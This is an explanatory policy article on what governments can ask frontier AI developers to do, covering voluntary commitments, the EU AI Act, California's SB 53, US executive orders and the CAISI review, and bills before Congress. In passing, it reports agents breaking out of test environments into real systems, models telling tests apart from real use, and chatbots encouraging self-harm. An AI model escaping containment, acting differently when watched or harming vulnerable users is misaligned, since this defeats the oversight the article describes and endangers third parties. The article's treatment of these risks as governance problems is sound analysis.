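# What Governments Can Ask AI Developers to Do to Prevent Harm

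## Why governments make requests of AI developers

Governments ask the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the risk of serious harm from it. They may ask a company to share information, such as safety test results, or to change its conduct, such as by delaying a release or blocking certain uses. Compliance may be voluntary or required by a law that imposes fines. The practice took shape in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and by late 2026 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and California all had some version of it.

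AI developers are firms that train AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are among the best known. Most government requests concern their frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Three public bodies handle many of these requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government by agreement with developers. The European Commission's AI Office, in Brussels, supervises general-purpose models.

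### How a model is made and released

Governments can usefully ask for different things as a model is developed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

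Developers then refine the raw model through post-training, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. They also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful material. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

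Release means making the model available to others. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. These developers can watch for misuse, quickly add a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models benefit research and users with little money, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can remove their safeguards and run them without monitoring. A government therefore has to make any request of an open-weight model's developer before publication.

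A developer can also use a model inside the company, to write code or do research, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. This is called internal deployment. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything on sale, and outsiders know little about how the companies test or protect them. A rule that applies only at release does not cover internal deployment before then.

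### What the developer knows and who bears the harm

Governments have reason to make requests of AI developers because the people harmed by a model often know little about it. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while officials often know none of this. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning dangerous biological knowledge, so an official who cannot find out what the data contained lacks important information about the risk.

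Outsiders cannot easily close the gap by building a comparable model to study. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything, since doing so would give trade secrets to rivals and could show attackers where a model is weak. Giving some information to officials in confidence would reduce these risks, but it would do little for independent researchers, who would still lack access.

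Much of the harm affects people and companies that never dealt with the developer, such as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image or a company whose network an attacker breaks into with a model's help. Economists call this a market failure because the developer does not bear the full cost to society, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Injured people can sue, and some experts expect liability to provide basic protection. But a claimant may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when the records are private and responsibility is divided among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, and the user. Compensation also comes after the harm has happened, which makes it a poor remedy when the harm is very large.

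Competition also discourages caution, because a company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that does not. A request addressed to all the leading developers can ease that pressure, since companies that comply together do not fall behind one another. They could still fall behind developers abroad that the request does not reach, which worries governments that see AI as a strategic contest.

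Governments also make requests because models improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into effect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. A request is quick to make and easy to revise, so it suits a government that is still unsure what to require. It can also produce some of the missing evidence.

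Developers themselves do not fully understand their models. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output. Tests before release are an unreliable guide to behaviour in real use, and Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish between the two. Sharing the developer's findings with the government narrows the gap in what they know, but both may still be wrong about the model.

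### What governments ask for

Requests come in six broad kinds, which often travel together:

- Disclosure: the developer publishes, or gives to officials in confidence, what it knows about a model's abilities, risks and limits.
- Testing: the developer lets a government body or outside experts probe the model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, preferably before release.
- Incident reports: the developer tells officials when something has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or serious misuse.
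- Contact with officials: the two sides agree who will call whom, and the developer gives notice of important releases and discoveries.
- Stronger safeguards: the developer improves the barriers against harmful use or behaviour, for example the classifiers (automatic filters) that catch dangerous requests.
- Restriction or withdrawal: the developer limits who can use a model, delays its release or takes it off the market.

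The first four mainly require a developer to spend staff time and give up some secrecy. Tighter safeguards can annoy legitimate users because a filter may block their work by mistake, and a withdrawal costs revenue from the day it starts.

A developer may decline a government's request without breaking the law. An order creates a legal duty, and a company that ignores it faces a penalty. Under licensing, the developer may not release the model until an authority approves it, so the authority can stop a launch by delaying or not responding.

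### From promises to law, and back to review

The US government began with voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight of them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text, which covers several of the kinds of request above. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and reports on each significant new model. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. Other commitments covered marking AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

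The commitments had large gaps. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover products already on the market. The text set no penalty for breaking a promise. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September. In October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to submit the results of their internal safety tests to the government.

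The next round of commitments was international. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' G42, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks, including the thresholds beyond which it would consider them intolerable. This round went further than the last because the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. However, the companies set the thresholds themselves, with government input only "as appropriate".

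Not every framework included the promise to stop. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

By then two legislatures had begun to turn the practice into law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models started to apply a year later. Providers can sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk (the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models), including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California followed in September 2025 with Senate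 Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. The Seoul signatories had promised much the same voluntarily, which suggests that government requests can give legislators a model for later laws.

In the United States, meanwhile, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. His administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. The institute kept testing AI models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up the industry. The agreements it had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 remained in effect, though the administration renegotiated their terms.

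The mood changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos Preview model was good at finding flaws in software, a skill that hackers could use against critical networks. By early May officials were discussing safety tests for new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* pointed out that many of the ideas under discussion had already been in the order that Trump revoked. The administration was divided between economic and technology advisers, who worried about complicating the launch of new products, and national security staff, who worried about a major cyberattack. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before launch.

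### A request that worked like a licence

A launch later in June 2026 showed how close a government request can come to licensing. OpenAI had told the government about its plans for a new family of models, GPT-5.6, and about what they could do. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Press accounts described a stronger government role. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration was approving access "customer by customer" and had approved roughly 20 customers.

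CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. OpenAI released the model to the wider public on 9 July, after the administration gave its approval (Quartz, 2026).

The June order described participation as voluntary, so OpenAI could formally have refused. But the government had other tools. That same month, a Commerce Department export control order led Anthropic to take two new models offline. It is hard to say how much that influenced OpenAI, which also said it favored a phased release because the model was a marked step up in capability and tests could not cover every way of using it. The company called the limited preview the best route to a wide launch within weeks, but objected to such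 a process as "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, raised a more basic objection, that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement carried by AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A licensing statute would normally set out the test a model has to pass, how long the authority has to decide, and how to appeal, but a company that merely agrees to a request has none of these.

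According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Later that month, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review their new models before UK AISI tested them. The reason given, as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), was that "they're American companies".

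## Choosing a measure that fits the harm

Before asking a developer for anything, a government has to decide which harm it wants to prevent, who could stop it, and when. The answers can rule out measures that sound sensible in general. For example, testing a model before release doesn't prevent an accident during its development, and a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy that a criminal has downloaded and runs elsewhere.

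The right time to act depends on how the harm unfolds. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for harms that build up slowly. For damage that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

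Experts largely agree on who should act. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. For nearly every risk, the panel gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the public the most exposed. However, the researchers defined responsibility to include both duty and ability, so a high score may mean only that a developer ought to stop a harm, not that it can.

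### The range of measures

Governments have many measures to choose from. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 from 13 documents and sorted them into the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy. The documents came from governments, standards bodies and researchers, and included a draft of the EU's code of practice and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. An item counted as a mitigation only if it was an action that makes a risk less likely or less damaging.

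The team began with four documents and tried several ways of grouping their measures, for instance by the risk they address or by who carries them out. The grouping that fitted the most measures combined the stage of an AI system's life with whether a measure works on the technology or on people's behaviour. They then tried this structure on further documents and revised it where measures did not fit. After three rounds they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which held all but 16 of the measures.

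The taxonomy does not say which measures an outsider can observe. That matters to a government, which will struggle to check on a measure it cannot see. The four categories differ a good deal in this respect:

| Category and share of measures | Examples | What a government can see from outside | What it needs the developer's help to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process (36%) | Testing, control of training data, staged release, monitoring after release | Who can get access to a model, and when | Internal test results, training data, monitoring records |
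| Governance and oversight (30%) | Risk committees, whistleblower protection, rules for halting development | Published policies | Whether a committee has ever delayed a launch |
| Transparency and accountability (21%) | Model documentation, incident reports, access for outside researchers | What the developer has published | Whether it is accurate and complete |
| Technical and security (12%) | Protection of weights, training against harmful behaviour, content filters | How a released model responds to test prompts | Security of the weights, safeguards on unreleased models |

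The shares reflect how often the documents mention each type of measure. The researchers did not assess which measures work or what they cost. Two documents, from the British government and the US standards agency NIST, supplied 373 of the 831 items, so the way they list measures strongly affects the shares. The researchers also found that the documents use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities by different people. A government that asks for red teaming should therefore specify who will attack which system and what they will look for.

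### What experts recommend

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to rate 27 measures. Seventy-six completed the survey, about six of whom worked in industry. They judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

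Incident reporting, together with the sharing of security information, ranked highest, with 70–91% of participants agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70–86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62–87% for third-party audits before deployment. When participants chose the ten measures that would work best in combination, almost two-thirds included the audits. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures feasible, so feasibility did little to narrow the choice.

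These figures are opinions about ideal conditions. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. A government making a voluntary request cannot assume any of this, and several participants complained about how much depended on these assumptions. The survey also dates from the time of GPT-4o, before agents could do long tasks on their own.

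A later exercise showed that even a strong consensus can be wrong. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some, chosen at random, could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity experts, to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. About 5% did, a slightly smaller share than in the group with only the internet. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. The trial could not show how well safeguards work, because the organisers had removed them from some of the models.

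Experts have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months.

The 46 experts in that survey estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With AI at that level, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. These are only forecasts, but the screening would have to be done by DNA suppliers, whom a request to an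 AI developer would not reach.

The 2026 panel of Saeri and colleagues also expected "pragmatic" efforts to cut the five-year risk of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. But the researchers did not define those efforts or ask which measures would work. With so little evidence on outcomes, a government has to judge each measure by how it would act on a particular harm.

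### A criminal using a model for cyberattacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which hackers used AI or credibly seem to have used it, lists 177 cases for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. In 79 of the 177, the AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself. The database covers only published cases, so part of the rise may be due to closer attention to such attacks. Some of the operations are large. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes extortionists who approved each stage of an AI-run process aimed at an estimated 62 organisations.

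The developer can intervene before release, by limiting who gets the model, and again when a criminal asks the model for help. The target can also protect itself by fixing its software.

Safeguards act on this harm most directly. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned to improve its detection. But a ban usually comes after some misuse, and the criminal can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Criminals can also split a harmful job into steps that look innocent. Stricter filters would catch more of these steps, but would also block security staff who probe their own networks in much the same way. Identity checks would make it harder for banned customers to return, but 9% of participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues thought such checks infeasible, the highest share for any measure.

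Testing before release can show that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws. It can also show how easily someone can get past the model's safeguards. These results give officials grounds to ask for a staged release in which defenders get the model first. Publishing them warns companies to fix their systems quickly, but it also shows criminals which model would be useful to them.

Incident reports come too late to help the first victim, but they may protect later ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate, about the operations it disrupted. Another developer can use such a report to look for the same group among its own customers. Public records are a poor substitute, since the database names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases since 2023. In the rest, officials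 would not know which developer to approach.

### An agent that breaks out of a test

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser. Developers test agents in closed environments, for example by having them attack mock targets. If the environment has a gap, the agent may reach someone else's real systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins of this kind in 2026.

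More testing before release could make this harm more likely, because the testing itself creates the risk. Whoever runs the test is best placed to prevent a break-in. They can cut the test environment off from the internet, keep working passwords out of it, watch the agent's actions live and be ready to stop the agent. A government has to ask for these controls before the test begins, and its request has to cover unreleased models. Filters that block misuse by customers would not help much, because the agent is working for the developer.

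Outside testers could still be useful if they examined the environment as well as the model and tried to find a way out of it themselves. A developer could also tell officials in confidence how it contains its agents.

Incident reports are especially valuable here because the owner of the invaded system may not know about the intrusion, or may blame a human hacker. A prompt report lets the owner repair the damage and other developers check their setups. Reports of near misses, in which an agent tries to leave and fails, can provide the same warning without anyone being harmed. But few governments seem ready to receive such reports. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

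### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, or tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed drug. The harm happens after release, usually in a private conversation. The developer and any separate company that runs the app can intervene when the model replies. Parents or doctors could also step in, but they may not know about the conversation.

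A typical safety framework would reveal little about the risk to vulnerable users. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. A government worried about vulnerable users would have to ask for more specific information, such as how often users mention self-harm and how the model responds.

Tests that ask a model one question at a time can catch crude failures, such as giving instructions for an overdose, but they are likely to miss harm that develops over weeks of conversation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that harm often comes from the sum of a system's behaviour across contexts and its effects on users. Testers would therefore need to simulate long relationships with a chatbot, and researchers would need to follow real users after release.

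A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of distress, direct users to a helpline or restrict children's access. It is harder to know whether these safeguards protect anyone. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of countermeasures for young people, separates those that have only been proposed from those that someone has built or evaluated. It also notes that some evaluations measured the accuracy of a component rather than protection from harm. A product's filter might recognise almost every message about self-harm, but if the product responds clumsily, a distressed user may move to one with fewer safeguards.

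Incident reporting is difficult because the developer has the conversation but seldom learns what the user did next, while a family or hospital may know the outcome but not what the chatbot wrote. A reporting channel open to users, relatives and doctors could combine this information. One report may prove little about the cause, but a pattern across many could justify changing the model. Such channels get little attention in the documents behind the mitigation taxonomy, where only 19 of the 831 measures concern users' rights and ways to seek redress.

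### Acting on what the developer reveals

Disclosure, testing and incident reports produce information, which reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Officials who learn that a model is good at hacking have to warn likely targets or seek a delay, and the developer has to fix the weaknesses that testers find. Many safety frameworks include "if-then commitments", which set out in advance the safeguards a developer will apply if a model reaches certain thresholds in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed such thresholds, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. So test results sometimes change what developers do, at least when they have committed to a response in advance.

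Publicity might change companies' conduct even without such a commitment. A company that must publish its test results has a reason to improve them first, since customers, investors, journalists and courts may read them. Employees can also hold managers to a written promise. Some participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues favoured transparency because it would expose risks that companies overlook and make them accountable to outsiders.

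There is little evidence yet that this works for AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and in February 2026 they thought it too early to judge the effects of the new transparency laws. Publicity also works only if outsiders learn of a company's carelessness and can punish it. Parents can choose another chatbot for their children, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have been the developer's customers, and outsiders may hear of an escaped agent only if the developer tells them. Publicity can also make candid companies look worse. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of how criminals use its models, while a company that investigated less, or kept quiet, would have a cleaner public record.

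Publicity is therefore likely to help most with consumer products, and a government would be unwise to rely on it for the other two harms. Before asking for information about those harms, it should decide who will read the answer and what they can do if the answer reveals a problem. Test results are unlikely to prevent much harm if they arrive the day before a launch at an office with no authority to ask for a delay.

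## Choosing the legal footing: agreement, law or pressure

A government that wants a developer to run a test or delay a launch needs some basis for asking. It can seek a voluntary agreement, pass a new law, demand information under an existing one, use emergency or trade powers, or attach conditions to its purchases.

| Footing | Speed | Reach | Legal risk for the government | If the developer refuses |
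|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Days to months | Only companies that agree, but on any subject they agree to | Low, unless officials back the request with threats | No legal penalty |
| Statute | Months or years, often with a further delay before duties apply | Every company that meets the definition and does business in the jurisdiction | A court may strike down part of it | Fines or court orders, and under some proposals a ban on release |
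| Legal demand for information | Weeks to months | Information that serves the purpose of the law behind the demand | The company may argue that the demand exceeds that law | Court enforcement or penalties |
| Emergency or trade powers | Days | Whatever the older law happens to control, such as exports | Courts tend to defer on national security, but a novel use invites a challenge | Heavy fines or prosecution |
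| Purchase conditions | Months | Companies that want government business | A rejected supplier may sue | Lost contracts |

An agreement can give officials access that no statute entitles them to, such as to an unreleased model, but the company can withdraw. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms before joining the US review under Executive Order 14409, because giving officials early access puts intellectual property at risk and the order leaves the details of how to protect it to later negotiation. The firm also warns that if most of the industry takes part, participation can become the expected standard of care, and a company that stayed out may look careless when something goes wrong.

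A statute binds companies that would not have volunteered. The EU passed the AI Act, and California passed SB 53. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which also protects employees who report safety concerns. But passing a statute is slow. In summer 2026 the main AI bill in the US House of Representatives took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to formal introduction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that fast for Congress. The bill then went to committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

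Officials can use an existing law to demand information without waiting for the legislature, but they can ask only for what serves that law's purpose. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, which has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has no general mandate to prevent AI catastrophes. A demand for information also does not require the company to change its model.

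Trade powers can work within days. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department sent a private letter restricting foreign access to it (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency actions, so a company has little chance of a quick reversal. But Congress wrote those controls to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, so officials can use them to cut off access to a model but have to bargain for anything else, such as a better filter.

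Purchase conditions need less legal backing, because any customer can decide what to buy. California has a certification scheme for AI vendors that sell to the state, and Ropes & Gray expects such standards to influence other buyers. However, how well a condition works depends on how well the government can check that vendors meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a plan to require an assessment for government contracts would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

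Governments can also use their buying power to punish companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how Anthropic tried to negotiate terms for supplying AI for classified systems. The administration has since fought in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank, a liberal critic of the administration, believes OpenAI took note of this when it signed its own defence contract.

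### Biden's use of the Defense Production Act

The boldest American attempt to compel information from AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950. The act lets the president direct industry to meet national defence needs, for example by putting government orders ahead of those of other customers. It also lets the government require companies to provide information, with refusal punishable by a fine or prison. Officials had mostly used that power to survey industries for weak points in the supply of military goods.

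President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department, including on their safety tests. About three months later, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the administration was putting the duty into effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But the reporting duty did not give the government power to stop a release if the results were bad. Companies had agreed on categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials could not easily compare developers' results.

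Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Republicans and the industry saw the order as an overreach. Critics doubted that the Act, which Congress had passed to secure supplies for national defence, covered the safety of a commercial chatbot. If it did, a president could impose reporting duties on almost any important industry without asking Congress. Defenders could reply that the Act defines national defence broadly, that some of the tests concerned help with weapons, and that the order required only information. No court settled the matter before the order ended.

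Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which his party's platform called "dangerous" and a hindrance to innovation. When he revoked it in January 2025, the reporting duty lost its basis. A president can create a duty quickly by executive order, but the next president can remove it just as quickly.

Trump has not invoked the Defense Production Act against AI developers. But Axios notes that the tests Biden wanted reported covered jailbreaks, and that a jailbreak later set off the export controls on Anthropic. One person familiar with that dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks might have prevented the controls. That is plausible, but keeping Biden's order would not necessarily have been enough, because it initially had no such scale.

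### Is the American review voluntary?

Before the voluntary review existed, some people in the industry already feared it would become a hidden licensing system. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

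The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft order about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that officials who helped to choose the "trusted partners" with early access to a model could favour some companies over others, and that a voluntary programme might become the template for a compulsory one. But they thought dropping the order would be worse, because officials would still get access to new models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

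Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Under Section 3(c), the review may not be read as "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Center for American Progress argues that events soon made that sentence meaningless. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later, and in August the administration kept its finished framework for the review secret. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional.

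According to Axios, the White House replied that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. Sam Altman called the process "very productive".

The reply may well be legally correct, but it poorly describes what happened. Altman had told users it was "bad news" that the model would not get the open launch the company had planned.

The think tank's account also goes too far in suggesting that the administration was punishing companies that did not comply with its requests. The Commerce Department seems to have acted against Anthropic because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. The framework did not yet exist, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it. The think tank itself allows that the action may have been legitimate. OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release, and no developer is known to have launched a model over the government's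 objection, which would be the real test of whether the administration punishes noncompliance.

On the evidence so far, "licensing in practice" describes the GPT-5.6 launch better than "voluntary", although the government's hold over OpenAI came from bargaining power, not a legal right to refuse permission. This should worry people on both sides, because if the White House made no decision about GPT-5.6, OpenAI had nothing to appeal, and Congress and the public had nothing to examine. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model before an election, or who holds back a competitor of a company his family has invested in. It has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under an unpublished framework.

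The pressure is no longer limited to single launches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No federal statute requires them to.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with rules. By early December 2026 it had passed none of the proposals before it, but they had become much stricter over six months.

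The first serious one was a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework and let licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, examine whether they followed it and whether it was good enough. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and given CAISI a statutory basis, but most of CAISI's tasks were to study, advise and write voluntary guidelines. Federal testing of models would also have been voluntary, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

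In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the core of this draft as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how much more the government could demand. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell a new under secretary in the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly audit, and the very largest would have to retain an auditor who could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

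The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have limited the president as well as the companies, and stopped officials from using export controls for that purpose.

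However, the auditors would have the difficult main task of judging whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is partly a judgment about how much danger the public should accept, and the bill would leave much of it to private firms in a market that barely exists. Discussing a similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

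Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own proposal. In September, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plan would also have let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic circulated a draft too, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than before.

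Around the start of December, two more proposals appeared, and Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations for the assessments.

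The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also make developers limit the growth of their models' capabilities and maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

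Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. The Act would also add a lot to CAISI's workload. In the summer of 2026, Axios put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needed $84 million a year just to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. Without more money, evaluators could delay models, or pass them without proper scrutiny to avoid delays.

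### Objections to a statute

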